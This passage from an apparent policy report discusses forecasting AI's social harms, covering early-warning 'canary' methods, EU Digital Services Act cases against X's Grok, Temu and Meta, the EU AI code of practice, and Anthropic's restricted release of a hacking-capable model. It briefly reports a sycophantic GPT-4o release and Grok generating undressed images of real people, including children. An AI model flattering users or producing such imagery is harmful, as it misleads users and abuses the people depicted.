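2. They draw a diagram with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would help bring about the second.
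3. The milestones with arrows to many others become the canaries, the signs to monitor most closely.

If the effect in question is a shortage of experienced accountants, the experts might draw arrows from "AI agents can do a month's bookkeeping unsupervised" to "software companies include agents in standard packages", "small businesses stop hiring bookkeepers" and "accounting firms take on fewer trainees". The last of these might have only one outgoing arrow, to the shortage itself, so the bookkeeping milestone would be the canary.

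Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking experts only about what they know. Machine-learning researchers, for example, should describe the limits of the methods they use every day, and these limits can serve as milestones. The diagrams show why experts disagree, which a survey of predicted dates does not. A canary, or early warning sign, could also give the public time to debate whether they want an effect before it seems inevitable.

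Cremer and Whittlestone call the method a prototype. Its main weakness is that the diagram shows only what experts believe about causes. Experts who drew one in 2019 for the misuse of language models would probably have put state propaganda at the centre and spam at the edge. The method also works best for capabilities, because one technical advance often makes several others possible. For a systemic harm, a measure such as the number of trainee vacancies may be a better warning sign than any model capability, even though fewer arrows lead out of it. The warning would come later, but the measure is much closer to the harm in the chain of causes.

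Real canaries were useful because the gas that killed miners affected the birds first. A good artificial canary also needs to share a cause with the harm and respond to it sooner. Stack Overflow banned answers written by ChatGPT in December 2022, within days of the chatbot's launch, because people could produce plausible but wrong answers faster than volunteers could check them. Kolt calls this "a canary in a coalmine", and it shared a cause with the later floods of submissions to Clarkesworld and arXiv. But Kolt chose this sign after it had occurred, and nobody knows how many similar signs were not followed by wider harm. Choosing signs in advance would let researchers count how many were followed by such harm and how many were not.

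Somebody also has to be responsible for acting on the warning sign. OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o even though testers were uneasy about it.

### Grok and the duty to assess risks

The EU's Digital Services Act in effect requires the largest platforms to make forecasts. They must assess their systemic risks every year, and also before they deploy any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Each assessment must consider the severity and probability of each risk.

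In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could get its built-in chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real people, including children, so that they appeared undressed. A short written request was enough. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which put the number of sexual images of children at 23,000 or more.

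The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an investigation on 26 January into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features, and whether it submitted a risk assessment before deploying them. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, writes that X will have to produce such an assessment. If X writes it only now, it will describe harm that has already happened.

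According to Vergnolle, X's three annual reports on systemic risk do not mention Grok, and one rates the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it in the reports. The Commission has not yet decided whether X broke the law, and Vergnolle was still treating the case as open on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began.

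Predicting this harm would have taken little skill. Nearly all the deepfake videos that Deeptrace found in 2019 were pornographic, so anyone who used that as a base rate would have expected people to misuse an image editor in this way. Most of the harm was also misuse against individuals, which is systemic in the law's sense but not in this report's. The case therefore tests whether a platform has to look for an obvious risk, and we can learn less from it about how well a platform has to forecast an obscure one.

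*What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) reports that the Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million and faulted its assessment for relying on general information about online commerce. Temu had not examined its own service, including whether its recommendations promoted illegal products. A company that can measure its own effects should not use an industry average instead. But before a feature is released, it has no effects to measure, and comparable services may be the best evidence available.

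In the second case, the European Commission announced on 3 December 2026 a provisional finding that Meta had not properly assessed the severity and probability of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The risk had stayed largely the same through Meta's first four annual reports. If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

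Platforms write these forecasts about themselves, and they have an incentive to predict little harm because they can later say they were honestly mistaken. A forecast of serious harm would be evidence against a company that released the feature anyway. Large fines for careless assessments help to counter this incentive, but only if regulators can tell a careless forecast from a careful one that turned out to be wrong.

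### Forecasts in the EU's code of practice

The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the EU published in July 2025, is more explicit about forecasting. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter divide each systemic risk into tiers, usually based on what a model can do. They then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and developers have to explain the assumptions behind it and how uncertain it is.

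Signatories also estimate, in numbers or in words, how likely and how severe the harm from a model would be, and compare the estimate with limits they set beforehand. They must leave a safety margin in case the estimate is wrong. Their evidence can include past incidents, forecasts of general trends and expert interviews.

Setting limits before the results are in makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away, and capability forecasts with dates attached can at least be scored. But the code requires every signatory to assess four specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Only the last is mainly about society, and it would not cover the loss of trust in cover letters or the flood of scientific papers. Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks, but the code gives them less help with these.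 They send their full reports to the Commission and publish summaries at most, so outsiders may never learn how accurate the forecasts were.

### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Instead, it staged the release through a programme called Project Glasswing, giving the model first to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software.

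In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, examined the public evidence. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear whether Mythos was also much better in practice at finding them. Within two months, the evidence had partly confirmed Anthropic's warning about what the model could do.

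Anthropic's decision also depended on a forecast that attackers would do serious damage with the model if they could use it. Neither Epoch AI's review nor anyone else can confirm that forecast, because Anthropic kept attackers from using the model. The company also stood to gain from a reputation for dangerously powerful models, which is a reason to prefer outside tests to its own account.

The precaution caused fairly little disruption and was easy to correct. Most customers waited about two months, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The benefit was also limited. A lead of seven months over the trend suggests that other developers would have had similar models by about the end of the year. Researchers who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety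 put models that anyone can download 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A restriction like this can give defenders more time, but it can't permanently keep attackers from getting the same ability.

Defenders evidently needed the time. By July, the same researchers were reporting that new models had raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. The practical gain that Epoch AI had called unclear in June was now visible, though Mythos alone may not have produced it. Nobody has shown how much worse October's rush to install patches would have been without Project Glasswing.

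### Waiting for evidence

The Mythos restriction lasted about as long as it took outsiders to check the warning. Often the alternative is to release a system, watch what happens and take precautions only if it does harm. Suppose again that a warning means a 28% chance of harm and that the precaution costs *C*. Acting now costs *C* for certain. Waiting costs *C* only if the system turns out to be harmful, plus *D*, the damage it does before the evidence arrives. Waiting is therefore better if

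*0.28 × (C + D) < C*,

which means that *D* must be less than about 2.6 times *C*. If the precaution costs $15 million, it pays to wait unless the system would do more than about $39 million of damage in the meantime. This is a strong argument for patience when evidence comes quickly. It also assumes that the precaution would work just as well later and that somebody is collecting the evidence.

People who favour waiting can also point out that forecasters have tended to overestimate the size of AI's social harms and to misjudge who would cause them. Early precautions can therefore be aimed at the wrong target, as OpenAI's were when it limited the length of GPT-3's output. If the company had waited for evidence of actual misuse, it might have tackled spam first.

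The case against waiting is strongest where evidence takes a long time to arrive. Good evidence about Facebook's effect on students' mental health took 18 years, and *D* includes everything that happened to them before then. Scientists may also demand a great deal of proof, and the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* criticises those who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm. That standard protects a journal from publishing mistakes, but a regulator who adopts it in effect decides that missing a real harm matters less than raising a false alarm.

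Precautions also cannot wait for evidence of harm when a step cannot be undone. The researchers in Singapore stressed that once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), its risks spread irreversibly and other people can remove its safeguards fairly easily. Evidence of harm would then come too late to help with that model. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can still withdraw it, so it needs to know much less before release.

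The Singapore group recommended doing more than waiting or holding back. For effects on mental health, it proposed trials in real use with a cautious, gradual rollout, as in medicine. It also made society's resilience a research priority, because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention was not enough. Faster repair of software flaws, for example, helps whether the attackers are criminals or governments, so it doesn't depend on a forecast of who they will be. The group also said that developers already had methods that could have prevented many recent incidents, so preventing those did not require more evidence.

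A few measures are so cheap that even a poor warning justifies them. For example, an AI product might reduce people's trust in email from strangers, with a possible loss of $100 million. A survey of a few thousand people to measure that trust might cost $50,000, which is worth paying if it raises the chance of preventing the loss by at least one in 2,000. The survey has to take place before the release, because nobody can measure afterwards how much people used to trust such email.
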